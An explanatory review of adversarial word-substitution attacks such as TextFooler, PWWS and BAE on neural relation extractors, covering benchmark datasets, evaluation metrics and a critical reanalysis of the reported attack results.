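# Robustness of neural relation extraction to altered text, and what it means for deployed information extraction

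## What does a relation extractor do, and what does its accuracy score measure?

Relation extraction is the task of naming the relation that a text states between two entities, such as a person and an employer. It is one part of information extraction, which turns free text into structured records of entities, relations and events. Question-answering systems use these records, as do knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of entities linked by relations. Most relation extractors of the past decade are neural networks that learn from labelled sentences, and they do well on test sentences that resemble their training data. A robust extractor also stays correct when the wording changes or the text comes from a different source.

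### From sentence to stored fact

*Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the task with a sentence from an obituary. The sentence names two survivors of Mike Penner: his brother John, a copy editor at the Times, and Lisa Dillman, a sportswriter at the same paper who was once married to Penner. If someone marks Penner as the subject and Dillman as the object, the classifier receives the words and the two marked positions, scores every label on a fixed list, and returns the one with the highest score. The right answer is "spouse", because the labelling rules count former spouses. If the marked pair is Dillman and "Times", the right answer is "employee of". If it is Penner and "copy editor", the right answer is "no relation", because the copy editor is John. Since the sentence is the same in all three cases, the model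 has to pick out the words that connect the marked pair. That was hard in 2015, when the best system in TAC KBP, an evaluation of automatic fact-gathering run by the US standards institute NIST, missed the link between Penner and Dillman.

In a working system, the classifier is one of several components. An entity recogniser finds the names in the text. A linker then decides which Penner and which Times the text refers to, often by matching each name to an entry in a public database such as Wikidata. Next, the classifier labels each pair of entities, and the system stores each relation it finds as a triple (Mike Penner, spouse, Lisa Dillman), which becomes one link in a knowledge graph. *OpenNRE* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source toolkit that offers recognition, linking and classification. Some systems find both entities and relations with a single model.

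The standard tests cover only the classifier and supply sentences with the entities already marked, so their scores do not count mistakes by the recogniser or the linker. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues built reached an F1 (a score from 0 to 100, defined below) of 65.1 on marked sentences. When they combined it with hand-written patterns in a complete system that answered queries over about 50,000 documents, the F1 was 26.7, a record at the time. The two tests differ in more than the extra components, so the gap does not measure only the recogniser's and linker's errors.

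### Model families

Convolutional networks slide small filters along the sentence, each sensitive to a short run of words, and keep the strongest responses. *Classifying Relations by Ranking with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) describes an early example. Recurrent networks, mostly of a type called LSTM, read the sentence word by word, updating a summary as they go. The PA-LSTM of Zhang and colleagues also weights each word by its content and by its distance from the subject and the object.

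Graph-based models such as C-GCN start from a grammatical parse of the sentence, remove branches far from the path between the two entities, and pass information along the remaining links. BERT-type encoders first learn general patterns of language from large text collections. Researchers then train them further on labelled relations, usually with special markers around the two entities. SpanBERT is a variant that is first trained to predict whole runs of missing words.

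Prompted large language models receive a written instruction containing the sentence and the permitted relations, sometimes with a few solved examples, and write out the answer. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues, 2025) describes encoders as dominant since BERT and the use of generative models as growing. Researchers also fine-tune generative models on labelled relations, so a large language model used for relation extraction is not always a prompted one.

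### The test sets and their labels

Four collections of labelled sentences, one of them with corrected versions, recur in the research on robustness.

| Test set | Text | Labels | Origin of the labels | Share with no listed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2010 Task 8 | 10,717 sentences from the web | 9 relations, each with a direction, and "Other" | Two annotators per sentence | 17.4% |
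| TACRED | 106,264 sentences of news and web text | 41 relations and "no relation" | Crowd workers | 79.5% |
| Re-TACRED | 91,467 of the TACRED sentences | 40 labels | New crowd workers, after qualification tests | 63.2% |
| Wiki80 | 56,000 sentences from Wikipedia | 80 relations | Automatic, then checked by people | None |
| NYT10 | About 695,000 *New York Times* sentences | 53, including "N/A" | Automatic | 74% in training, 96% in test |

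SemEval-2010 Task 8 began as a contest. It covers general relations, such as Cause-Effect and Content-Container, between common nouns, never between named people or companies. The organisers, Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *SemEval-2010 Task 8*, gathered about 1,200 candidate sentences per relation by searching the web for phrase patterns, using over a hundred patterns for most relations. Two annotators labelled each sentence independently. They agreed on 95.8% of the Content-Container candidates but only 58.2% of those for Entity-Origin, and the organisers dropped any sentence without a consensus label. The search method affected the data, since many of the Content-Container queries centred on a few typical objects such as boxes and suitcases. The sentences are also short, averaging 19 words against 36 in TACRED.

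TACRED takes its text from the TAC KBP evaluations of 2009 to 2014, and its relations concern people and organisations, such as spouse, job title, place of birth and founder. According to Stanford NLP, which publishes the dataset, the "no relation" class is very large because most pairs of entities in real text have none of the listed relations, and a model trained without such pairs would wrongly assign relations to them.

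The crowd workers' labels turned out to be much less accurate than the first check suggested. Zhang and colleagues had looked at 300 random examples and judged 93.3% of them correct. Three years later, in *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) ran 49 models on the development and test sentences and selected those where at least half of the models disagreed with the crowd label. Trained linguists reviewed these sentences and changed about half of the labels. One sentence reported a man's arrest at Havana airport, and the crowd had labelled Havana as his city of residence. The error rate for the whole dataset is likely lower, because these sentences were chosen as likely to be mislabelled. In a control group of easy sentences, the linguists changed 8.9% of the test labels. Correcting the labels of 998 of the 15,509 test sentences, about 6%, raised the average F1 of the 49 models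 from 62.1 to 70.1.

In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) had crowd workers relabel the entire dataset, with one question in every five a control whose answer was known. The new labels differed from the old in 23.9% of sentences. Stoica and colleagues call all of these old labels incorrect, which is a little strong, because they had also redefined some relations. An organisation now needed only a branch in a city, where the old rule required its headquarters, and a person and a pronoun for that person now counted as an identity relation. A good part of the 23.9% must come from these new rules. They also removed nearly 14,000 sentences in which the marked words covered only part of a name or were otherwise unclear, which makes the remaining test easier.

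SpanBERT's F1 went from 69.7 on TACRED to 85.3 on Re-TACRED. A narrower comparison by Stoica and colleagues better shows the effect of the labels, because it includes only relations whose definitions had stayed the same. Replacing only the test labels raised SpanBERT's score from 75.0 to 78.9, so the old test labels had understated its performance. Training on the new labels as well raised the score to 84.9, so the old training labels had made the model worse.

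Wiki80 comes from FewRel, a dataset for learning relations from very few examples. According to *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification* (2021), software used Wikidata to assign FewRel's entities and relations, and people then verified them. Every relation has 700 sentences, whereas some relations appear more often than others in natural text. Wiki80 also has no class for unrelated pairs, as *Knowledge-Enhanced Relation Extraction Dataset* (2022) notes. A model trained on it has to assign one of the eighty relations to any two entities, even unrelated ones.

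The NYT labels come from distant supervision, which labels text without human work. Software takes a fact from a database, here Freebase, finds sentences that mention both entities, and gives each sentence the fact's label. If the database lists a woman as head of a company, a sentence that only mentions her visit to the company's car park is still labelled as saying she heads it. If the database lacks a fact, a sentence that plainly states it is labelled "N/A". For *Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021), Gao, Han and colleagues had four annotators read each of 9,744 test sentences and found that about 53% of the entity pairs were wrongly labelled. Of the facts that the automatic labels asserted, 69.1% were right, and the labels captured only 33.9% of the facts in those sentences. The sample leaned towards sentences likely to contain a relation, so the 33.9% figure may not hold for the other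 sentences. Several versions of the dataset are in circulation. Arzt and colleagues use one with 24 relations, where half of the positive examples are of a single relation, a place containing another place.

### Precision, recall, F1 and accuracy

Take one relation, say "spouse". Let TP be the number of sentences to which the model correctly gives that label, FP the number to which it gives the label wrongly, and FN the number of true "spouse" sentences that it misses. Then:

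precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

accuracy = correct answers / all sentences

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is closer to the lower of the two. The hand-written patterns that Zhang and colleagues tested on TACRED had a precision of 86.9% and a recall of 23.2%. The plain average of these is 55%, but the F1 is 36.6%.

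When an extractor handles many relations, its results can be combined as micro or macro F1. Micro F1 pools the counts over all relations, so common relations affect it most. Macro F1 averages the scores of the individual relations, so rare and common relations count equally. Both usually leave out the "no relation" class, so a correct "no relation" prediction doesn't raise the score. Reporting a relation where none exists still lowers precision, and missing a relation still lowers recall.

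The TACRED test set has 15,509 sentences, and 12,184 of them are labeled "no relation". A program that ignores the text and always answers "no relation" therefore gets 78.6% accuracy (79.5% over the whole dataset). But it finds none of the 3,325 relations in the test set, so its recall and F1 are both zero.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Misleading Relation Classifiers by Substituting Words in Texts*, report plain accuracy for the models they attack. On TACRED, their convolutional model reaches 80.6%, which is about 320 more correct sentences than the baseline program that gives every sentence the same answer. Their best BERT-type model reaches 88.5%. On Wiki80, the convolutional model reaches only 67.1%, but this is a far larger improvement over the baseline, which would score about 1% there.

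Even on SemEval, where the "Other" class is small, the choice of measure changes the result by several points. Han and colleagues report 84.0% accuracy and an F1 of 88.0 for the same type of BERT model. Some papers mix up the two terms. *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Sustainable Neural Relationship Classifiers* (2021), a study of attacks on six extractors, gives SpanBERT an "accuracy" of 69.1% on TACRED before any attack. This figure is almost certainly an F1, since an accuracy of 69.1% would be worse than always answering "no relation".

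The title of that 2021 paper, published in the journal *Sustainability*, contains another loose term. The paper uses "sustainable" and "sustainability" to describe models whose accuracy holds up when the wording changes. The usual word for this is robustness. The paper does not measure energy use or emissions, and the classifiers it calls sustainable are ordinary ones.

### Measuring an attack

An adversarial example is a sentence that someone has deliberately altered to make the model err without changing the correct answer. The 2021 paper uses this SemEval sentence: "Traffic vibrations on the street outside caused the movement of the light." The marked entities are "vibrations" and "movement", and the relation is Cause-Effect. If an attacker replaces "caused" with "produced" and the model switches to "Other", the new sentence is an adversarial example, because a reader still sees a cause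 and an effect. Formally, the attacker wants F(S) = y, F(S′) ≠ y, and a similarity between S and S′ above some threshold, where F is the model, S is the original sentence, S′ is the altered one, and y is the correct relation. The similarity threshold only approximates the real requirement that y is still correct for S′.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's terminology for the wider field, and the summary in the OECD's 2026 entry of the same name lists the corresponding headings as attacker goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the 2021 paper, the attacker can send sentences to the model and see its answer or its confidence, but has no access to its parameters or training data. This is a black-box attack, whereas a white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals. The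 attacker may alter any words except the two entities, and any wrong label counts as success.

Two numbers then describe the outcome. Accuracy under attack is the share of test sentences that the model still answers correctly after the attacker has altered them. Attack success rate is the share of sentences on which the attack causes an error, and papers disagree about the share of what. Suppose a test has 1,000 sentences. The model first answers 900 correctly, which is a clean accuracy of 90%, and the attack breaks 600 of those. Then 300 correct answers remain:

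accuracy under attack = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

attack success rate over all sentences = 600 / 1,000 = 60%

attack success rate over sentences first answered correctly = 600 / 900 = 67%

The rates in the two papers are not directly comparable because they are calculated over different sets of sentences. Jiang and colleagues use all sentences, while the 2021 paper uses only sentences that every tested model had first answered correctly, 500 from SemEval and 1,000 from TACRED.

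Counting over all sentences also makes weak models look more robust than they are. If a second model gets only 600 of the 1,000 sentences right at the start and loses 400 of them to the attack, the attack's success rate over all sentences is 40%, compared with 60% for the first model. But the attack broke two in three of each model's correct answers, and the second model ends with 200 correct answers while the first has 300. If the clean accuracy is stated, a reader can divide the rate over all sentences by it to get the rate over the correct ones.

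## How does a word-level attack on a relation extractor work?

In a word-level attack, a program changes the words of a sentence one at a time and checks after each change whether the model still gives the right label. It can't try every combination, because a sentence with ten changeable words and 50 possible replacements for each has about 120 quadrillion versions (51 to the power of 10). Most attacks therefore use a greedy search, which finds the words that affect the model most and changes those first.

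In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) describe a software library that builds attacks from four parts: a goal, such as causing any wrong label; a transformation, which generates changes; constraints, which rule out unsuitable changes; and a search method, which determines what to try next. Eight of the 16 published attacks they rebuilt this way rank the words by importance and change them in that order.

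### Ranking, replacing and checking

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, the best-known attack of this kind, for general text classifiers. It needs only the model's confidence scores. To rank the words of a sentence S with correct label y, the program deletes each word w in turn and records how far the confidence in y falls:

I(w) = F_y(S) − F_y(S without w)

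Here F_y is the model's confidence in y. If the deletion also changes the predicted label, to z for example, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in z:

I(w) = [F_y(S) − F_y(S without w)] + [F_z(S without w) − F_z(S)]

It then drops stop words such as "the" and "of" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar. Ranking the words makes the attack much more effective. On short movie reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

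Starting with the top-ranked word, the program collects up to 50 replacements from a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings lie close together. TextFooler uses an embedding tuned for finding synonyms. It discards candidates with a different part of speech, puts each remaining one into the sentence, and compares the sentence before and after the change. For this comparison, a separate neural network called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns the two versions into vectors P and Q, and the program computes the cosine of the angle between them:

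Sim(P, Q) = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σ pᵢ² × √Σ qᵢ²)

The program discards candidates below a set threshold. If any of the remaining candidates change the model's label, the program picks the one among them that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most lowers the model's confidence in y and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if the program runs out of words before the label changes.

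The strictness of these checks affects the success rate. Without the sentence comparison, BERT's accuracy on the movie reviews fell further, to 6.2%. Published thresholds can also differ from the ones in the code. The TextFooler paper gives a minimum similarity of 0.7 between a word and its replacement, but TextAttack's developers concluded from the released code that the real value was 0.5, and they used that in their version.

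### How PWWS and BAE differ

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes its replacements from WordNet, a large database that groups English words by meaning. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, also changed the ranking. Their program marks each word as unknown, where TextFooler deletes it, and records the fall in confidence as the word's saliency. It also tries every synonym of every word in advance and notes the largest fall, ΔP, that any synonym of that word achieves. The score that sets the order is

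H(wᵢ) = softmax(saliency)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

where softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. A word that matters to the model but has no effective synonym therefore drops down the list. This avoids many useless changes. Against a convolutional model on film reviews, ranking by saliency alone left an accuracy of 9.6% after changing 14.4% of the words, and the combined score left 5.5% after changing only 3.8%.

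PWWS has no sentence-level similarity threshold, so it relies on WordNet to preserve the meaning. It can also replace a name with another of the same type, one that is common in the data but never appears in texts with the input's correct label. TextAttack's version omits name replacement because that step requires the whole dataset and its true labels in advance.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, but it chooses replacements by blanking out a word and having the language model BERT fill the gap. This gives words that suit the rest of the sentence. BAE can also insert a new word next to an existing one. On Amazon reviews, replacement alone cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 96% to 36%, and replacement followed by insertion cut it to 14%.

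BERT's predictions fit the grammar but may change the meaning. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, "the food was good", BERT may well replace "good" with "bad". To catch such cases, they require a similarity of at least 0.8 between the original and altered sentences, and any replacement word must have the same part of speech as the original word.

Researchers still use these attacks as standard tests. *WADBERT* (2026), which presents a detector for malicious web requests, includes TextFooler and BAE in its evaluation.

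### The procedure on one sentence

An attack on a relation extractor normally leaves the two entities unchanged, because the extractor's task is to identify the relation between them. In the earlier Cause-Effect sentence, "Traffic vibrations on the street outside caused the movement of the light," the entities are "vibrations" and "movement". TextFooler's stop-word list also excludes "on", "the" and "of", so the attack can change only "Traffic", "street", "outside", "caused" and "light".

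The confidences in this example are invented. Suppose the model gives Cause-Effect 0.92 and "Other" 0.04. Deleting "street" lowers Cause-Effect to 0.91, so the importance of "street" is 0.01. Deleting "caused" lowers Cause-Effect to 0.30 and raises "Other" to 0.55. The label has changed, so the longer formula applies:

I(caused) = (0.92 − 0.30) + (0.55 − 0.04) = 1.13

The program therefore tries to replace "caused" first. Suppose the embedding gives "triggered", "provoked", "produced" and "reason" as candidates. The program drops "reason" because it is a noun, and tries the others. The confidence in Cause-Effect is 0.81 with "triggered" and 0.74 with "provoked". With "produced" it falls to 0.41, below the 0.52 for "Other", so the label changes and the attack ends after one replacement. If "produced" had not changed the label, the program would have kept "provoked" and moved on to the next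 word in the ranking.

Attacks on text classifiers often succeed after a single change. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that most of its successful attacks on misinformation classifiers replaced only one word.

TextAttack's version of TextFooler applies the similarity check only to texts of at least 15 words. The traffic sentence has 12, so only the word-level filters would protect its meaning. The original BAE had a similar gap. TextAttack's code quotes an email from one of BAE's developers saying that the threshold fell to 0.1 for inputs under 15 words, which accepts almost anything. If BERT replaced "caused" with "followed" or "matched", the sentence would still be good English but would no longer state a cause. PWWS can go wrong on words with several senses. WordNet lists "make", "have" and "get" as synonyms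 of "cause", so PWWS could produce "vibrations had the movement of the light", which makes no sense. SemEval sentences average 19 words, so many of them must be too short for the similarity check to protect them.

### The 2021 attack on six extractors

*Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Sustainable Neural Relationship Classifiers*, by Ijaz Ul Haq, Zahid Younas Khan and colleagues, adapts this procedure to relation extraction. The study covers three models trained on SemEval (a convolutional network, an LSTM with attention, and R-BERT) and three trained on TACRED (PA-LSTM, C-GCN combined with PA-LSTM, and SpanBERT). On average, Ul Haq and colleagues changed fewer than 20% of the words in the 500 SemEval and 1,000 TACRED sentences they attacked.

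Their main innovation is a way to find important words without querying the model. It uses TF-IDF, a formula from document search that gives a high score to words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others. For SemEval, they made nine documents, one for each relation, out of the test sentences that all the target models had classified correctly. The score of word i in document j is

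TF-IDF(i, j) = (nᵢⱼ / Σₖ nₖⱼ) × log(N / dfᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is how often the word occurs in the document, the sum is the document's total number of words, N is the number of documents, and dfᵢ is the number of documents that contain the word. Suppose "caused" makes up 100 of the 5,000 words in the Cause-Effect document and occurs in two of the nine documents. With natural logarithms, its score is 0.02 × log(9/2), or about 0.03. "The" occurs in all nine documents and scores zero, since log(9/9) = 0.

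According to Ul Haq and colleagues, the resulting lists contain almost 70% of the words that matter for classification. The formula may explain some of the missing words. "From" is a strong sign of the Entity-Origin relation, but it probably also occurs in sentences for every other relation, in which case it would score zero. Their combined method first looks for a sentence's words in the list for its relation. If the list fails, it deletes words and queries the model instead.

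Once it has an important word, the program changes either its characters or the word itself. There are five character changes, and all of them leave the first and last letters alone:

- inserting a symbol or a space ("res ulted")
- repeating a letter ("proffessor")
- swapping two neighbouring letters ("recieved")
- deleting a letter
- replacing a letter with a similar-looking character or a capital ("b0mbs", "atteNded")

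A reader can still recognise a word whose spelling has been altered, but the model may have no useful representation of it. To change whole words, the program can substitute a synonym from the same kind of embedding that TextFooler uses, swap the word with its neighbour, or repeat some unimportant words. It tries every type of change and keeps the version that gives the model the lowest confidence in the correct label. Its stop-word list is shorter than TextFooler's and omits prepositions, so the program can change them, which is how "from" became "against" in one published example.

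In a TACRED sentence about a man named Jupp and his wife Pat, the program changed "wife" to "bride" and "husband" to "hubby", and switched the order of "hubby" and the verb after it. The model's prediction changed from "spouse", with 92.4% confidence, to "other family", with 84.2% confidence.

Replacing words with synonyms worked best on TACRED. On SemEval, repeating unimportant words worked about as well as synonyms against the convolutional and LSTM models, and better against R-BERT. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that SemEval's training sentences already express the same relation with several different words, such as "caused" and "resulted", while TACRED's use only a few.

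### Accuracy after the attack, and transfer to other models

These are the results of the combined method, in percent. For TACRED, the "before" scores are F1.

| Model | Test set | Before | After character changes | After word changes | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | SemEval | 81.2 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| LSTM with attention | SemEval | 83.4 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 11.1 |
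| R-BERT | SemEval | 87.7 | 22.5 | 20.6 | 14.2 |
| PA-LSTM | TACRED | 62.6 | 12.9 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| C-GCN with PA-LSTM | TACRED | 64.5 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 14.9 |
| SpanBERT | TACRED | 69.1 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 18.2 |

The two BERT-type models kept the highest scores on their test sets, and the program had to change more words to fool them. Even so, word changes cut R-BERT's score from 87.7% to 20.6% and SpanBERT's from 69.1% to 23.1%.

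Ul Haq and colleagues also tested transfer, or whether a sentence altered to fool one model fools another. This matters for security because an attacker who can't query the target could prepare sentences on their own model. On SemEval, sentences altered to fool R-BERT also fooled the convolutional network 78.1% of the time and the LSTM 69.4% of the time, but sentences altered to fool those two models fooled R-BERT only 32.9% and 31.5% of the time. The pattern was the same on TACRED, with higher rates. Sentences altered to fool SpanBERT fooled the other two models about 80% of the time, while sentences altered to fool those models fooled SpanBERT 52.3% and 58.6% of the time.

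These transfer rates are higher than TextFooler's on longer texts. When Jin and colleagues took film reviews altered to fool one model and tested them on another, the second model still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. For sentence pairs from an inference test, which are much shorter, the figure was 49% to 68%. Short texts may therefore explain part of the high transfer in relation extraction. The TF-IDF lists may also contribute, because the program used the same lists against every model trained on a dataset and so often changed the same words.

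### Problems with the study

The word lists don't fit the study's black-box threat model. To build them, an attacker needs labelled sentences for every relation and has to know which sentences all the target models classify correctly. An outsider would rarely have either. A public benchmark could supply the labels, but a company's own extractor may use a different set of relations. The lists also come from the same pool of correctly classified test sentences as the 500 and 1,000 sentences the program then attacked, so the attack used information about the sentences it was tested on.

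This matters less for measuring a model's weaknesses, because an evaluator has the labels anyway, and the altered sentences fool the model however the program chose the words. In the study, the version that ranked words only by deletion, without lists, also succeeded on 81% to 88% of sentences. The combined method scored higher, at 91% to 97%, which Ul Haq and colleagues attribute to the combined strengths of the two rankings. This is odd, because deletion already tests every word directly, and it isn't clear what a general list for the whole relation would add.

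The claimed saving in queries is also doubtful. Ranking by deletion alone took 1,215 to 1,487 calls to the classifier for the 500 SemEval sentences, and the combined method took 376 to 395, about 70% fewer. On TACRED, the percentage saved was about the same, with calls falling from 2,571 to 3,019 for deletion alone to around 800 for the combined method. The lists alone needed no calls but succeeded less often, on 72% to 83% of sentences.

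These totals come to two or three calls per sentence for ranking by deletion, but the method needs one call for each word it deletes. A 19-word sentence with two one-word entities should take about 17 calls, and 500 such sentences about 8,500. The column may instead count important words, since the study reports finding an average of three per sentence. In *READ*, Li, Hogan and Shang (2024) measured TextFooler at about 74 queries per SemEval sentence and 227 per Re-TACRED sentence, including the queries that test replacements.

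The count also leaves out the calls needed to make the lists. Someone has to run the model on the SemEval test set to find out which sentences it classifies correctly, and that takes 2,717 calls. The lists saved between about 840 and 1,090 calls per model, so they would reduce the total only for an attacker who went on to alter many more sentences.

A bigger problem is that the table's "before" accuracies probably come from the whole test set rather than the attacked sentences. All the target models had classified every attacked sentence correctly, so each model's accuracy on these sentences was 100% before the attack. The "before" scores are instead within four points of the same models' scores on the whole test set. If the "after" scores describe the attacked sentences, R-BERT's accuracy under word changes fell from 100% to 20.6%, a drop of 79 points rather than the 67 that the table implies.

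The attack success rates don't match either. For sentences that a model first answered correctly, the success rate and the accuracy under attack must add up to 100%. Under word changes, the study reports a success rate of 90.8% for R-BERT, which would leave an accuracy of 9.2%, not 20.6%, and 92.1% for SpanBERT, which would leave 7.9%, not 23.1%. The two figures add up to more than 100% for all six models and both kinds of change. The mismatch is larger if the accuracies refer to the whole test set, because a fall from 87.7% to 20.6% would mean that the attack broke 76.5% of R-BERT's correct answers, not 90.8%.

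The after-attack accuracies are safer to cite than the success rates because they agree with most of the study's other results. The same numbers appear in its retraining test, and their averages appear in its human ratings. On the most cautious reading, word changes cut SpanBERT's score by two thirds and every other model's by a larger fraction.

The exception is a comparison with three older attacks, TextFooler, PWWS and PSO, which Ul Haq and colleagues adapted to leave the entities unchanged. The comparison lists word-change results of 13.1% for C-GCN with PA-LSTM and 18.4% for SpanBERT, but the main results give those figures for character changes. The main results for word changes are 18.7% and 23.1%, which would make the new attack weaker than all three older ones against both models.

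A separate test with fixed entities found much lower success rates. *Normal vs. Adversarial* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) ran TextFooler and PWWS against two BERT-type extractors. TextFooler fooled the standard BERT model on 48.5% of the Wiki80 sentences and 35.2% of the TACRED sentences that the model had classified correctly. PWWS succeeded on 22% to 32% across both models and datasets. Most of these sentences came from the training data, where a model tends to be more confident, and this may account for much of the difference. The study appeared in April 2021, a month before Ul Haq and colleagues published what they describe as the first test of relation extractors with adversarial examples.

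Ul Haq and colleagues tested six models, each on a single dataset, which can't establish their further conclusion that no open-source relation extractor is robust to such changes. But the weakness is not limited to those six models. In later tests by Li, Hogan and Shang, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a newer extractor, FineCL, from 92.7% to below 20% on SemEval, although in those tests the attack could also change the entities.

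## How much of the measured fall in accuracy is real?

Two later studies also attacked relation extractors by changing words, with very different results. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues turned about 31% of their models' correct answers on Wiki80 into wrong ones, and 16% on TACRED. In 2024, Li and colleagues did the same to 91% on Wiki80 and 69% on Re-TACRED. The gap is partly due to which words each program could change. Both results depend on the original label still fitting the altered sentence, and readers who checked such sentences did not always think it did.

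### An attack limited to nouns and verbs

Most word-level attacks query the model to find out which words matter. Jiang and colleagues instead chose words by part of speech, reasoning that nouns and verbs carry most of a sentence's content. Their program skips the two entities, all proper nouns, and linking verbs such as "is". For each remaining noun and verb in order, it looks up synonyms and hyponyms (more specific words, such as "spaniel" for "dog") in WordNet. It gives each candidate the right grammatical ending and tries it on the model. If a candidate changes the label, the attack ends. If none does, the program keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence and moves to the next word.

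The attack covered the full test sets of Wiki80 (5,600 sentences) and TACRED (15,509 sentences). It targeted a standard BERT classifier, a variant called BertEntity that bases its answer on the two marked entities, and a convolutional network called PCNN. The average success rate was 30.8% on Wiki80 and 15.7% on TACRED, with 12% to 13% of the words changed. Allowing the attack to change adjectives and adverbs as well raised these rates only to 32.6% and 16.0%.

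Four older attacks on the same models gave results in a similar range. PWWS did best, with 38.1% on Wiki80 and 19.8% on TACRED. TextBugger, which both misspells and replaces words, reached 34.0% and 17.4%. The other two stayed below 15% on both datasets.

Jiang and colleagues argue that their attack is better overall because its sentences are cleaner. On Wiki80, it changed 12% of the words and left 0.6 grammatical errors per sentence, while PWWS changed 43% and left 5.2. Much of this advantage may come from capitalization. In the printed examples, the output of the older attacks is entirely in lower case. One PWWS sentence has only one replaced word ("turn" for "excluding"), but it also contains "german", "karlsruhe" and "france" without capitals. If the software counted these as changed words and as errors, that would explain the high PWWS figures.

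Altered sentences that fooled one model sometimes fooled the others. On Wiki80, PCNN misclassified 57.6% of the sentences that had fooled either BERT model, whereas the BERT models misclassified only about 15% of those that had fooled PCNN. The 2021 study also found that sentences that fooled the stronger model were more likely to fool other models. The 57.6% probably overstates the transfer, because PCNN gets a third of the unaltered Wiki80 sentences wrong and the count includes sentences it had already misclassified before they were altered.

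### An attack that could also change names

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether extractors rely more on the entities or on the words around them, so they let the attacks change both. They ran TextFooler, BAE and TextBugger from the TextAttack library, with their published settings, on 1,000 random test sentences from each dataset. The main target was FineCL, an extractor with extra pre-training for relations.

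TextFooler, the most damaging attack, cut FineCL's accuracy from 96.1% to 8.5% on Wiki80 and from 90.1% to 27.6% on Re-TACRED. On SemEval, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 18.1% in one of the paper's tables and to 15.9% in another. On Wiki80, accuracy fell to 26.3% under TextBugger and 37.8% under BAE, so the choice of attack changed the result by almost 30 points for the same model and sentences.

TextFooler altered an entity word in more than half of the attacked sentences on every dataset. In the paper's example, "Miettinen hired for WPS champ Sky Blue", changing the club's name to "Jeez Blue" made the model switch its prediction from an employment relation to no relation. This is a real error because the altered sentence still means that the club hired Miettinen.

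Changing an entity is riskier on SemEval, where the entities are common nouns. Suppose a sentence describes the kitchen of a cottage and the label is Component-Whole. If an attack replaces "kitchen" with "cuisine", the label becomes wrong, because a cuisine is not part of a cottage.

### The results on one scale

Jiang and colleagues define their success rate as a share of all test sentences, but their own counts show that they calculated it differently. The standard BERT model answered 86.21% of the 5,600 Wiki80 sentences correctly, which is about 4,828, and the attack fooled it on 1,439:

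1,439 / 4,828 = 29.8%

1,439 / 5,600 = 25.7%

The paper reports 29.8%. The same calculation reproduces the reported rate for all three models on both datasets, so the rates cover only sentences the model first answered correctly. Li and colleagues give each fall as a share of clean accuracy, which is the same quantity. The choice of denominator therefore explains none of the gap, and both sets of results can go in one table. The accuracies under attack in the first six rows are calculated from the published counts. All figures are percentages.

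| Study | Test set | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, nouns and verbs | Wiki80 | BERT | 86.2 | 60.5 | 29.8 |
| | Wiki80 | BertEntity | 87.1 | 62.2 | 28.5 |
| | Wiki80 | PCNN | 67.1 | 44.2 | 34.2 |
| | TACRED | BERT | 87.6 | 65.0 | 25.8 |
| | TACRED | BertEntity | 88.5 | 75.2 | 14.9 |
| | TACRED | PCNN | 80.6 | 75.7 | 6.2 |
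| Li and colleagues, TextFooler | Wiki80 | FineCL | 96.1 | 8.5 | 91.2 |
| | Re-TACRED | FineCL | 90.1 | 27.6 | 69.4 |
| | SemEval | FineCL | 92.7 | 18.1 or 15.9 | 80.5 or 82.8 |

The 2021 results do not belong in this table because their TACRED scores before the attack are F1 values, and the scores before and after the attack probably come from different sentences. The TACRED and Re-TACRED rows are only roughly comparable because the two datasets have different labels and Re-TACRED leaves out many unclear sentences.

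FineCL's clean score on Wiki80 is also uncertain. Li and colleagues report 96.1% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 sentences, but elsewhere in the paper they give the same model 91.6% on the full test set. A random sample of that size should come within about two points of the full-set score, so the difference is hard to explain by chance. The sample may have been easier, or the model may have come from a different training run, but neither would explain a fall to 8.5%.

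### Why one attack did so much more damage

Letting the attack change the entities seems to account for part of the gap. *Normal vs. Adversarial* (2021) kept entities fixed, and TextFooler's success rates there were about half of those for FineCL. However, the models differ, and most of the sentences in the 2021 test came from training data.

SemEval results suggest the opposite. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Sustainable Neural Relationship Classifiers*, Ul Haq and colleagues also ran a version of TextFooler that could not change the entities, and it still cut R-BERT to 19.2%. That is close to FineCL's 18.1% or 15.9%, where the entities could be changed. So TextFooler doesn't seem to need to change the entities to do this much damage, at least on SemEval.

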